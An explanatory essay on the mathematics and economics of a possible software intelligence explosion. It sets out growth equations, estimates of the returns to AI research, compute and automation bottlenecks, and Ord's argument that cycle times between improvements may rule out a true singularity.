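The proposed measure of capability is also a problem because it has an upper limit. It is based on the ratio of a system's error on a set of benchmark tasks to the lowest possible error, and it rises by one unit each time that ratio falls by a factor of about 2.7. The ratio can't fall below one. If a system's error starts at ten times the minimum, its capability can rise by at most 2.3 units before the tasks can no longer measure improvement, so capability on this scale cannot reach infinity under any growth equation.

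## Are the returns to AI research high enough for progress to accelerate on its own?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating through better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. Most forecasts of one start from an equation about human researchers, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. For AI, it becomes

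dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the efficiency of AI systems, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much researchers lose by working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team that improves A by 10% a year will manage only 5% a year once A has doubled.

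With a constant number of human researchers, the feedback exponent p is 1 − β, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Automation changes this because AI systems become the labour. If they do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, then doubling their efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them. So L = CA, and

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the power law from the previous section with p = 1 + λ − β, and it reaches infinity in a finite time if λ is greater than β. Economists usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Substituting λ = βr gives p = 1 + β(r − 1), so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the automated workforce, so the next doubling takes less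 time.

Suppose p is 1.2 and A starts at a growth rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant. By the formula for the date of infinity, A reaches infinity after about 7.2 years, or 0.72 years if growth starts ten times as fast. The table gives the same calculation for other values of r, assuming λ is 1.

| r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years to infinity | Years to infinity, ten times faster start |
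|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | never | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never | never |
| 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

The ratio r determines whether A reaches infinity, but how long that takes also depends on λ. If r is 1.25, lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 reduces p to 1.05 and extends the time from 7.2 years to 29. Yudkowsky's four-year series, in which every doubling takes the same amount of work, corresponds to an infinite r.

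### Estimates from chess, vision and language models

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated, because human and artificial labour enter the equation in the same way. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

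In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for five kinds of software. Epoch AI's summary of their work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, puts the most weight on computer chess, which has the best data. Volunteers working on the open-source chess program Stockfish test each proposed change and record how much it improves the program's rating. The researchers converted those gains into equivalent increases in computing time and used the number of tests to measure effort. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1.

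The estimates of r for the other four kinds of software are based on only an average growth rate for efficiency, with effort measured by the number of people publishing in the field. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. None was statistically distinguishable from 1. The same methods gave an r of about 0.25 for the whole US economy, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

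Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise with counts of published papers and extended it to language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) excludes 1, but the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include it.

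But Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their own inputs. Papers about language don't include all the research that improved language models. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of language models but owe much to work on vision. Ho and Whitfill instead tried using staff numbers and computing expenditure at OpenAI since late 2022. By their figures, efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year and the combined inputs at about 1.15, which makes r roughly 0.96. They had to leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

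The widest range comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They started from estimates like Epoch AI's, which mostly cover training efficiency, and multiplied them by up to two to account for improvements that multiply with better training, such as fine-tuning and running models faster. They thought new capabilities might add another factor of two. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 because past progress happened while computing power was growing fast.

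These adjustments are judgements, and the final range allows very different outcomes. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.5, the next three doublings take two, four and eight months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite in under three and a half months. Eth and Davidson calculate that even with r at 0.7, which is too low for progress to accelerate, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold within a year because the first few doublings come quickly.

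### How quickly the pace would rise

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so p = 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. On these assumptions, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. By then A has risen about 370-fold, and in the equation it reaches infinity two months later.

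The averaged λ is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. λ is supposed to measure losses from duplicated work, so it is normally at most 1. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold increase takes 23 months.

However, the calculation doesn't include any jump in speed when the AI workforce arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. In one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands. Even if λ is only 0.25, a workforce ten thousand times larger would make progress ten times as fast.

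That assumes expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. They still guess that full automation would soon cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the process:

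- diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work
- shortages of computing power for experiments and of data for training
- research tasks that are hard to automate
- processes that take a long time, such as training runs

The estimates of r address only the first. Even there, Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently a trained model runs. They also think that past growth in computing power probably biases the estimates upward. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep finding improvements that only help at ever larger scales.

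The supply of internet text for training is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can also learn by generating attempts and checking them. Chan and colleagues think AI research suits this approach too, because AI agents can test a change and quickly see whether it helped. In fields such as biology, models may have to wait for the results of real experiments.

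### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The step from L = CA to an explosion assumes that labour is the only input to research. But AI researchers also test ideas by training models, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed. A million automated researchers sharing the computers that a thousand people use today might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

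Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze the problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power and the laboratory responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The condition they derive for an explosion depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

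| Elasticity between labour and research computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, which is the same as r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight on computing power |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find. But then a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

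Even the middle case weakens the argument for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. Using that share as the weight γ divides every estimate of r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its interval stays above 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that pay became a smaller share of their combined spending on the two. Buyers behave this way when one input can replace the other, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

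They then measured experiments instead of raw computing power. If an idea has to work in the largest models, a useful experiment must be nearly as large as those models, which have grown enormously. The price of such an experiment therefore rose faster than pay, even though each computation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as happens when something becomes more expensive but is hard to replace. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

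So the same purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs computations or experiments at the frontier. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, and there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research. They assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they admit that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of computing. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but a different price calculation lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

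Eth and Davidson give reasons to think that experiments needn't grow as fast as frontier models. With better algorithms, training a model of any given ability takes less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments at that level each year. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier experiments, because they enlarge the frontier model by as much as they enlarge the experiment. A one-off improvement in extrapolating from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for an explosion either. Researchers would have to keep finding ways to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

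A ceiling on research effort rules out a singularity in these models, but the ceiling may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a milder compute shortage. With an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find, but a month at thirty times the current pace would still produce as much progress as two and a half years at the current pace.

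Ho and Whitfill propose to measure directly how much smaller computing budgets hold researchers back, by assigning budgets at random. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could do the second test at full scale, since it would require a training run as large as the biggest in the industry.

### Tasks that stay unautomated

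A similar bottleneck could come from people. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If production requires many tasks and machines get very good at some of them, the remaining tasks limit how fast output grows. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Suppose a piece of research takes a person one day of planning and one day of coding. If AI makes the coding instant, the person's output doubles, but further improvements in coding won't raise it again. This is why Aghion and his colleagues emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

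In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies their model to AI research and reaches a less demanding condition. He objects that the standard model combines all research labour into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI systems can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks they can do at all, and in efficiency, which is the amount of work a chip gets done on those tasks.

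Efficiency gains alone aren't enough for progress to accelerate on its own if people still have to do some of the research tasks. The limit on research output depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli measures this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, taken from an existing model of AI and growth. With that value, even unlimited computing power raises research output only 5.9-fold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90% of them. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If 26% were the share of tasks that AI could do, the limit would be 2.2-fold.

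Gains in capability alone fail to keep progress accelerating for a different reason. When AI systems learn new tasks but get no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work. The automated workforce doesn't grow, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli defines a separate r for each, and both values must exceed 1. AI systems never have to do every task, but the share left to people must shrink fast enough. If both conditions hold, progress keeps accelerating and reaches infinity at a finite date, because the model approaches a power law in the long run.

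For the efficiency condition, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. He estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold annually) and staff at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability condition takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" that the AI evaluation nonprofit METR measures, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how human working hours divide between short and long tasks, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work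 that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

This looks comfortably above the threshold, but the 60% comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. The loop can keep going only if that figure also holds for projects that last months. The choice of elasticity matters less, because even if tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the capability returns would fall to about 1.35, which is still above the threshold.

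Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the other 7%. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves a lot out. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

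The rate of efficiency progress is also the main source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

His figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. Two studies of training efficiency, one on language models and one on image recognition, give 0.99 and 0.92. The fourth estimate, from a study that retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, is only 0.09. The study accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a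 factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as computing power grows.

The first estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the last alone would give about 0.1. Tadepalli gives the last a weight of only one sixth. But a software intelligence explosion would happen on a fixed stock of chips, where gains that depend on scale are hardest to repeat. This seems a good reason to give the last estimate more weight, even though it concerns training efficiency and the model needs the efficiency of running AI systems.

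An r of 1.07 would also produce a very mild explosion. In the standard model with λ at 1, efficiency that starts out growing at 0.92 a year takes almost 17 years to reach infinity, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency raises its growth rate by only 57%. At the top of the interval, where r is 2.52, efficiency reaches infinity in 1.8 years from the same starting rate. Both cases count as explosions in the 49%.

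Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its results don't answer Whitfill and Wu's objection. It may also be too pessimistic about AI systems that choose research directions better than any human. It would count them only as more efficient at that task, whereas some forecasters expect their superior judgement to drive an explosion.

### Hardware and the rest of the economy

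Holding the stock of chips fixed makes an explosion harder to reach, because better chips would add to the gains from software. In the simplest case, where λ is 1 and better chips go into use immediately, the values of r for software and chips are summed.

Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the returns to hardware research have been about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both may be too high. If the estimates are right, returns this high would produce an explosion even without software progress. But Chan and colleagues focus on software, because hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

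Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) generalise the idea in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* In their model, research in one sector can raise research productivity in others, and AI is one sector in an economy-wide loop. They derive conditions under which automated research labour and economic output both reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues draw on the paper's finding that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. As in Tadepalli's model, the speed of automation can matter more than whether it is ever complete. Nobody has measured how strongly the remaining tasks would hold research back.

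Feedback through the wider economy makes the conditions for a singularity easier to meet, but it also involves slower processes, such as building factories. Jones's equation, Tadepalli's two conditions and the model of the wider economy are all continuous, so none of them includes the time that each round of feedback takes.

The omission matters when growth is explosive, though it made little difference for the economies Jones had in mind, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones's equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the benefit of extra researchers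 depends on how good the software already is. This rules out instant, unlimited progress but makes the returns harder to estimate.

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency starts doubling faster than a leading model can be trained today, well before it would become infinite. The ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while a training run for a leading model can now take three months or more.

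## What changes when every cycle of improvement takes time?

In the equation that Chan and colleagues used, A reaches infinity 67 days after the ninth doubling begins. If a company started a three-month training run at the beginning of that doubling, the run would still be in progress when A reached infinity.

Ord's August 2026 paper is about cycle time, which such equations leave out. He lists six ways AI could feed back into its own development. It could improve chip designs or the tools that make chips. It could make pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, quicker or more effective. It could also fine-tune its own weights or rewrite its harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep working on a task. All of these take time, so capability rises in steps.

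Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also works in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume jumps once per crossing. A smooth equation describes this well enough because the steps are so short, but many of the steps in AI research last months or years. The infinity that the smooth equations predict might be an artefact of their smoothness.

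### Counting cycles instead of years

Ord replaces dA/dt = f(A) with

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where Aₙ is the level after n cycles and f(Aₙ) is the amount that the next cycle adds. Mathematicians call this a difference equation. However fast f grows, A can't reach infinity after any particular number of cycles. It starts at a finite level and each cycle adds a finite amount, so after ten cycles A is the sum of eleven finite numbers. To get to infinity, it would need either a cycle that adds an infinite amount, which f never does, or infinitely many cycles.

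Suppose each cycle takes a year and f(A) = e^A. Starting from 1, A is 3.7 after one cycle, 45 after two and 3 × 10¹⁹ after three. After four, it has about 14 billion billion digits but is still finite. In the continuous equation with the same f, A reaches infinity in less than five months.

In continuous equations, only a narrow zone around A log A produced super-exponential growth that always stayed finite, but in difference equations all super-exponential growth stays finite. Even f(A) = A², the standard example of hyperbolic growth in continuous equations, gives a double exponential.

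### Ord's theorem

A difference equation counts cycles without dating them. Ord dates them by giving each cycle its own length, Tₙ, so the nth cycle finishes at time T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum length, only finitely many finish by any given date, and A is always finite. But if cycles keep getting shorter, infinitely many might fit into a finite period, as in Yudkowsky's four-year series of doublings.

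The theorem gives the exact requirement. A has a singularity if and only if

- the cycle times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total (the Zeno condition), and
- the gains from successive cycles add up without limit (the boundlessness condition).

To prove it, suppose first that the cycle times add up to infinity. Then only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. Suppose instead that the gains have a finite total. Then A never rises above its starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many cycles. So a singularity requires the cycle times to have a finite total and the gains to have an infinite one.

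If both hold, a finite number of cycles takes A past any given level, because the gains add up without limit. Those cycles finish before the date when the full series of cycle times ends. A therefore passes every level before that date, which is what a singularity means.

A loop must meet both conditions, and greatly exceeding one doesn't make up for failing the other. Chalmers's example of gains that halve at every step fails the boundlessness condition, so A would level off even if infinitely many cycles took place in an afternoon.

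Shortening every cycle by a fixed percentage easily meets the Zeno condition. If the first cycle takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into two and a half years. If each cycle also improves A by 10%, then after 50 cycles A is 117 times its starting level, a cycle takes 11 hours, and A will become infinite in less than five days.

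### The threshold for cycle times

The dividing line lies very close to Tₙ = 1/n. If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date. If they take 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many cycles fit into about 100.6 years. The two schedules stay close for many cycles, with the first million taking 14.4 years on the first schedule and 13.5 on the second.

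As with the growth equations, no single schedule marks the boundary between finite and infinite total time. Cycle times of 1/(n log n) add up to infinity, while cycle times of 1/(n(log n)²) have a finite sum, and including further logarithms produces closer and closer pairs. The thresholds match those for the growth equations because adding up cycle times is the same kind of calculation as integrating 1/f(A).

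Ord gives two examples to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first loop, cycle times shrink as 1/n and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, cycle times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and the nth cycle adds 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, even though its gains are tiny.

This is correct, but whether a loop is singular is a poor guide to how quickly people living through it would see the world change. Suppose both loops start at 1 and the first cycle takes a year. The loop with enormous gains goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. The loop with tiny gains is at about 70 after 50 years. It becomes infinite a century after the start, but one second before that it is only at about 2,200.

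The proof is short because the two conditions nearly define a singularity. A hyperbola also meets them if each doubling counts as a cycle, since its doubling times have a finite sum. The theorem alone therefore doesn't refute the continuous models. Ord also needs the empirical claim that real cycles cannot keep shrinking towards zero. He thinks it highly unlikely that they can, because every kind of improvement seems to require some minimum time.

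Continuous models make it hard to see the assumption that cycle times shrink. A curve gets steeper if each cycle adds more or takes less time, and the equation dA/dt = f(A) doesn't distinguish between the two. But only shrinking cycle times can make the slope infinite by a finite date.

### Where the smooth curve and the steps part

Under the equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, A reaches infinity after one year if it starts at 1. If improvements instead feed back only every three months, each cycle adds a quarter of A², using the value of A at the start of that cycle.

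| Year | Continuous model | Quarter-year cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 1 | infinite | 3.65 |
| 1.25 | – | 6.99 |
| 1.5 | – | 19.2 |
| 1.75 | – | 111 |
| 2 | – | 3,202 |

On the hyperbola, doubling from level A takes 1/(2A) years. That is six months at the start and three months once A reaches 2, halfway through the year. After that, A doubles in less than one quarterly cycle in the continuous model. The loop with quarterly cycles is 18% behind the hyperbola at six months and 42% behind at nine months. At twelve months, when the hyperbola reaches infinity, the loop is at 3.65.

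The stepped loop still accelerates after that, but only through larger gains per cycle, because its cycles never get shorter. Once A is large, each cycle roughly doubles the number of digits in A. In the third year, A is 2.6 million at three months, 1.6 trillion at six months, 7 × 10²³ at nine months, and about 10⁴⁷ at the end of the year.

Ord compares this to compound interest. At an annual rate of 100%, £1 grows in a year to £2.44 with quarterly compounding, £2.71 with daily compounding and £2.72 with continuous compounding. The length of the cycle makes only a modest difference to exponential growth, but when growth is faster than exponential, it can determine whether the result is a small number or infinity.

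The next table uses the same equation with other cycle lengths.

| Cycle length | A at the end of year 1 | When A passes a million |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.65 | 15 months after the end of year 1 |
| One day | 84 | 9 days after |
| One hour | 1,240 | 12 hours after |
| One second | 2.2 million | 18 seconds before |
| None (continuous) | infinite | 32 seconds before |

A loop with a fixed cycle time never reaches a singularity, but in these examples it reaches a million at most about a dozen cycles after the hyperbola does. If a cycle took an hour, the continuous model would be within about 20% of the correct level until the last day before the singularity.

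Anbar Jafari and colleagues take a common step in building these models, deriving a continuous equation from a loop of separate updates by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. They then propose to carry tests for a singularity from one version to the other. This can go wrong, as the table illustrates, because A is finite at the end of the year for every cycle length above zero and infinite only in the limit.

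### A fixed delay

Research doesn't really advance in a single jump at the end of each quarter. Ord therefore considers a second model, in which A rises smoothly but the rate of progress depends on the systems that existed one cycle earlier:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

A fixed delay, T, rules out a singularity. Until time T, the rate of improvement depends only on systems that existed before the start. Their capability was finite, so the rate is finite and A gains a finite amount. From T to 2T, the rate depends on the levels A reached during the first period, which were all finite, so the gain is again finite. The same argument applies to each later period, so A stays finite at every date.

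If f(A) = A², the delay is a quarter of a year and A was constant at 1 before the start, then A is about 2.9 after one year, lower than the 3.65 in the stepped model. In the second quarter, for example, the stepped model uses the level at the end of the first quarter, while the delay equation uses the lower levels from earlier in that quarter.

A shrinking delay can still produce a singularity if it falls to zero fast enough as the date approaches. Ord prefers the stepped version because it keeps the cycles separate and is easier to work with, but both versions lead to the same conclusion.

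Two months after Ord's paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took up his point about the time between rounds of improvement. In its basic model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and the average wait gets shorter as A rises. If each improvement doubles A and the other figures are the ones Chan and colleagues used, A reaches infinity after 19 months on average, with a standard deviation of 7 months.

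Separate steps don't by themselves prevent a singularity. In this model, as in the continuous one, an explosion is certain if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and impossible otherwise. But when Li and colleagues add a fixed deployment delay, A stays finite at every date, however short the delay.

Growth with the delay is still extremely fast. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of about r during each delay, so A grows as a double exponential. With r at 1.39, a system at 1,000 would reach roughly 14,000 after one delay, 580,000 after two and 97 million after three. Their work supports Ord's mathematics but narrows its scope, because it identifies the obstacle to a singularity as a minimum delay, not the fact that improvements come one at a time.

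### Overlapping cycles

AI companies start new projects before earlier ones finish. Suppose a company starts work on a new improvement every day, and each one takes three months to go from first idea to use. After the first three months, an improvement goes into use every day and A rises almost continuously.

This kind of overlap still doesn't produce a singularity. Everything that goes into use over the next three months comes from projects that are already under way, built with systems that already exist. The company can finish about 270 improvements in the first year, but at most four of them can form a sequence in which each builds on the last. The delay equation describes this case well, since it amounts to a loop with a new cycle starting at every moment. Release frequency is therefore a poor guide to cycle time, because an update that ships an hour after the previous one may contain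 work that began months ago.

Ord's argument is harder to apply when a new system joins projects already in progress. A model released on Monday might find a bug on Tuesday in a training method that people had spent months developing, completing a cycle of improvement in one day. Feedback would then arrive after a range of delays, some very short, and it isn't obvious which should count as the cycle time.

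The pure mathematics paper *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies equations in which a quantity's rate of change depends on a weighted sum of all its past levels, with weights that fall off exponentially with age. Ichida proves that if the rate equals this sum raised to any power above 1, the solution always reaches infinity at a finite time, however slowly the weights fall off.

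If f(A) = A² again and A is constant at 1 before the start, feedback spread in this way with an average delay of a quarter of a year makes A reach infinity after about 2.1 years. With a fixed delay of a quarter of a year, A never reaches infinity.

The singularity still occurs because some of the feedback has almost no delay. In this example, about 1% of the weight falls on the most recent day and about one part in eight million on the most recent second. When A is large enough, even that small part is enough to drive further growth. Ichida's equation was not designed for AI research, where no improvement feeds back instantly, since even a one-line change to a program has to run before it helps. If every improvement needs some minimum time to feed back, Ord's argument still holds. But it should use the shortest cycle that can keep delivering substantial gains rather than the average cycle,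 and that shortest cycle might be much shorter than a training run.

### Several loops at once

Ord notes that the loops differ enormously in length. Redesigning a harness can take seconds, designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks three loops by their delays. The software loop has the shortest delay because it only requires training new models, while chip production has the longest because it requires new factories.

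Ord argues that the fastest loop could not keep accelerating without progress in the others, because the very fast loops each improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research and would soon run out of improvements. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness still runs on the same model.

Suppose an agent can rewrite its harness in a minute, but no harness can make a given model more than 30% better at research. Even infinitely many rewrites would add at most 30% until the next model arrives, so this fast loop fails the boundlessness condition. It still speeds up progress. If every model in the quarter-year example worked 30% more effectively from its first day, A would be 12.9 at the end of the first year instead of 3.65.

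Feedback loops that take different amounts of time are another problem for the continuous models. In the earlier example, money for new chips raised the feedback exponent from 0.8 to 1.1, enough for a singularity. If that extra money takes two years to turn into working chips, past decisions have already fixed the chip supply for the next two years, so it can't respond to new software improvements. Only the software exponent of 0.8 applies during that period, so A is still finite at the end of it. The same is true of every later two-year period, so the singularity disappears.

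A feedback loop with a minimum delay can greatly increase growth, but it can't help raise the exponent above 1, which a singularity requires. The loops without a minimum delay have to do that by themselves. Forethought argues that improvements in software and chip technology together might sustain an explosion even if software alone could not. That may be true if "explosion" means rapid, accelerating progress, but the delays in making chips would keep progress finite at every date.

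### If growth stops at a finite level anyway

Ord has questioned how much the shape of the curve matters. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview he gave while working on the paper, he called an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. He said that if intelligence levels off not far above where AI is now, the exact shape of the curve "may end up being moot". He also pointed out that an exponential that doubles every week is very different from one that doubles every decade, and that the theory often gives little indication of which to expect.

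Ord gives a partial defence in his paper. Computer scientists classify problems using an imaginary computer with unlimited memory, and the classification is useful even though every real computer has limited memory. Ord hopes the division between singular and finite growth will be useful in the same way, but accepts that this is not guaranteed.

A measure of ability can become infinite even if ability itself has a ceiling. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system works between failures. An AI system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. If accuracy reached 100%, the number of tasks between failures would be infinite, though the system would only have stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the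 choice of measurement. He doubts that improvement on such a measure could drive a real explosion, because fewer failures don't necessarily make the research loop faster.

For measures that do have a ceiling, cycle time matters more when the ceiling is higher. In the worked example, cycle time would make little difference with a ceiling of 2. The hyperbola reaches it after six months and the loop with quarterly cycles after nine, and neither has accelerated much by then. With a ceiling of 1,000, the hyperbola reaches it just before the end of the first year and the stepped loop at the end of the second.

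In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith describes the usual scenario as AI passing some threshold and becoming godlike almost instantly. He increasingly doubts that this is the right thing to discuss. Ord's argument gives a specific reason to question the "almost instantly", at least if cycles take months. The hyperbola climbs from 10 to 1,000 in 36 days, whereas with quarterly cycles, A first exceeds 10 after a year and a half and first exceeds 1,000 six months later, with only one intermediate system, at 111, to study in between.

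## How long does a cycle take now, and how short could it become?

The worked examples above used a three-month cycle, roughly the time a company now needs to train a leading model from scratch. AI can also help improve AI in ways that take much less or much more time.

### The loops and what each could do alone

| What AI helps to improve | Time for one cycle | What limits it if nothing else improves |
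|---|---|---|
| The harness around a model | Seconds to hours | The model inside the harness |
| An existing model, by further training | Perhaps days to weeks | What the model learned in its first, long stage of training |
| A new model, trained from scratch | Three months or more, plus the research beforehand | The number of chips |
| Chip designs | Years | The factories that make the chips |
| Factories and manufacturing processes | Years to decades | Construction and physics |

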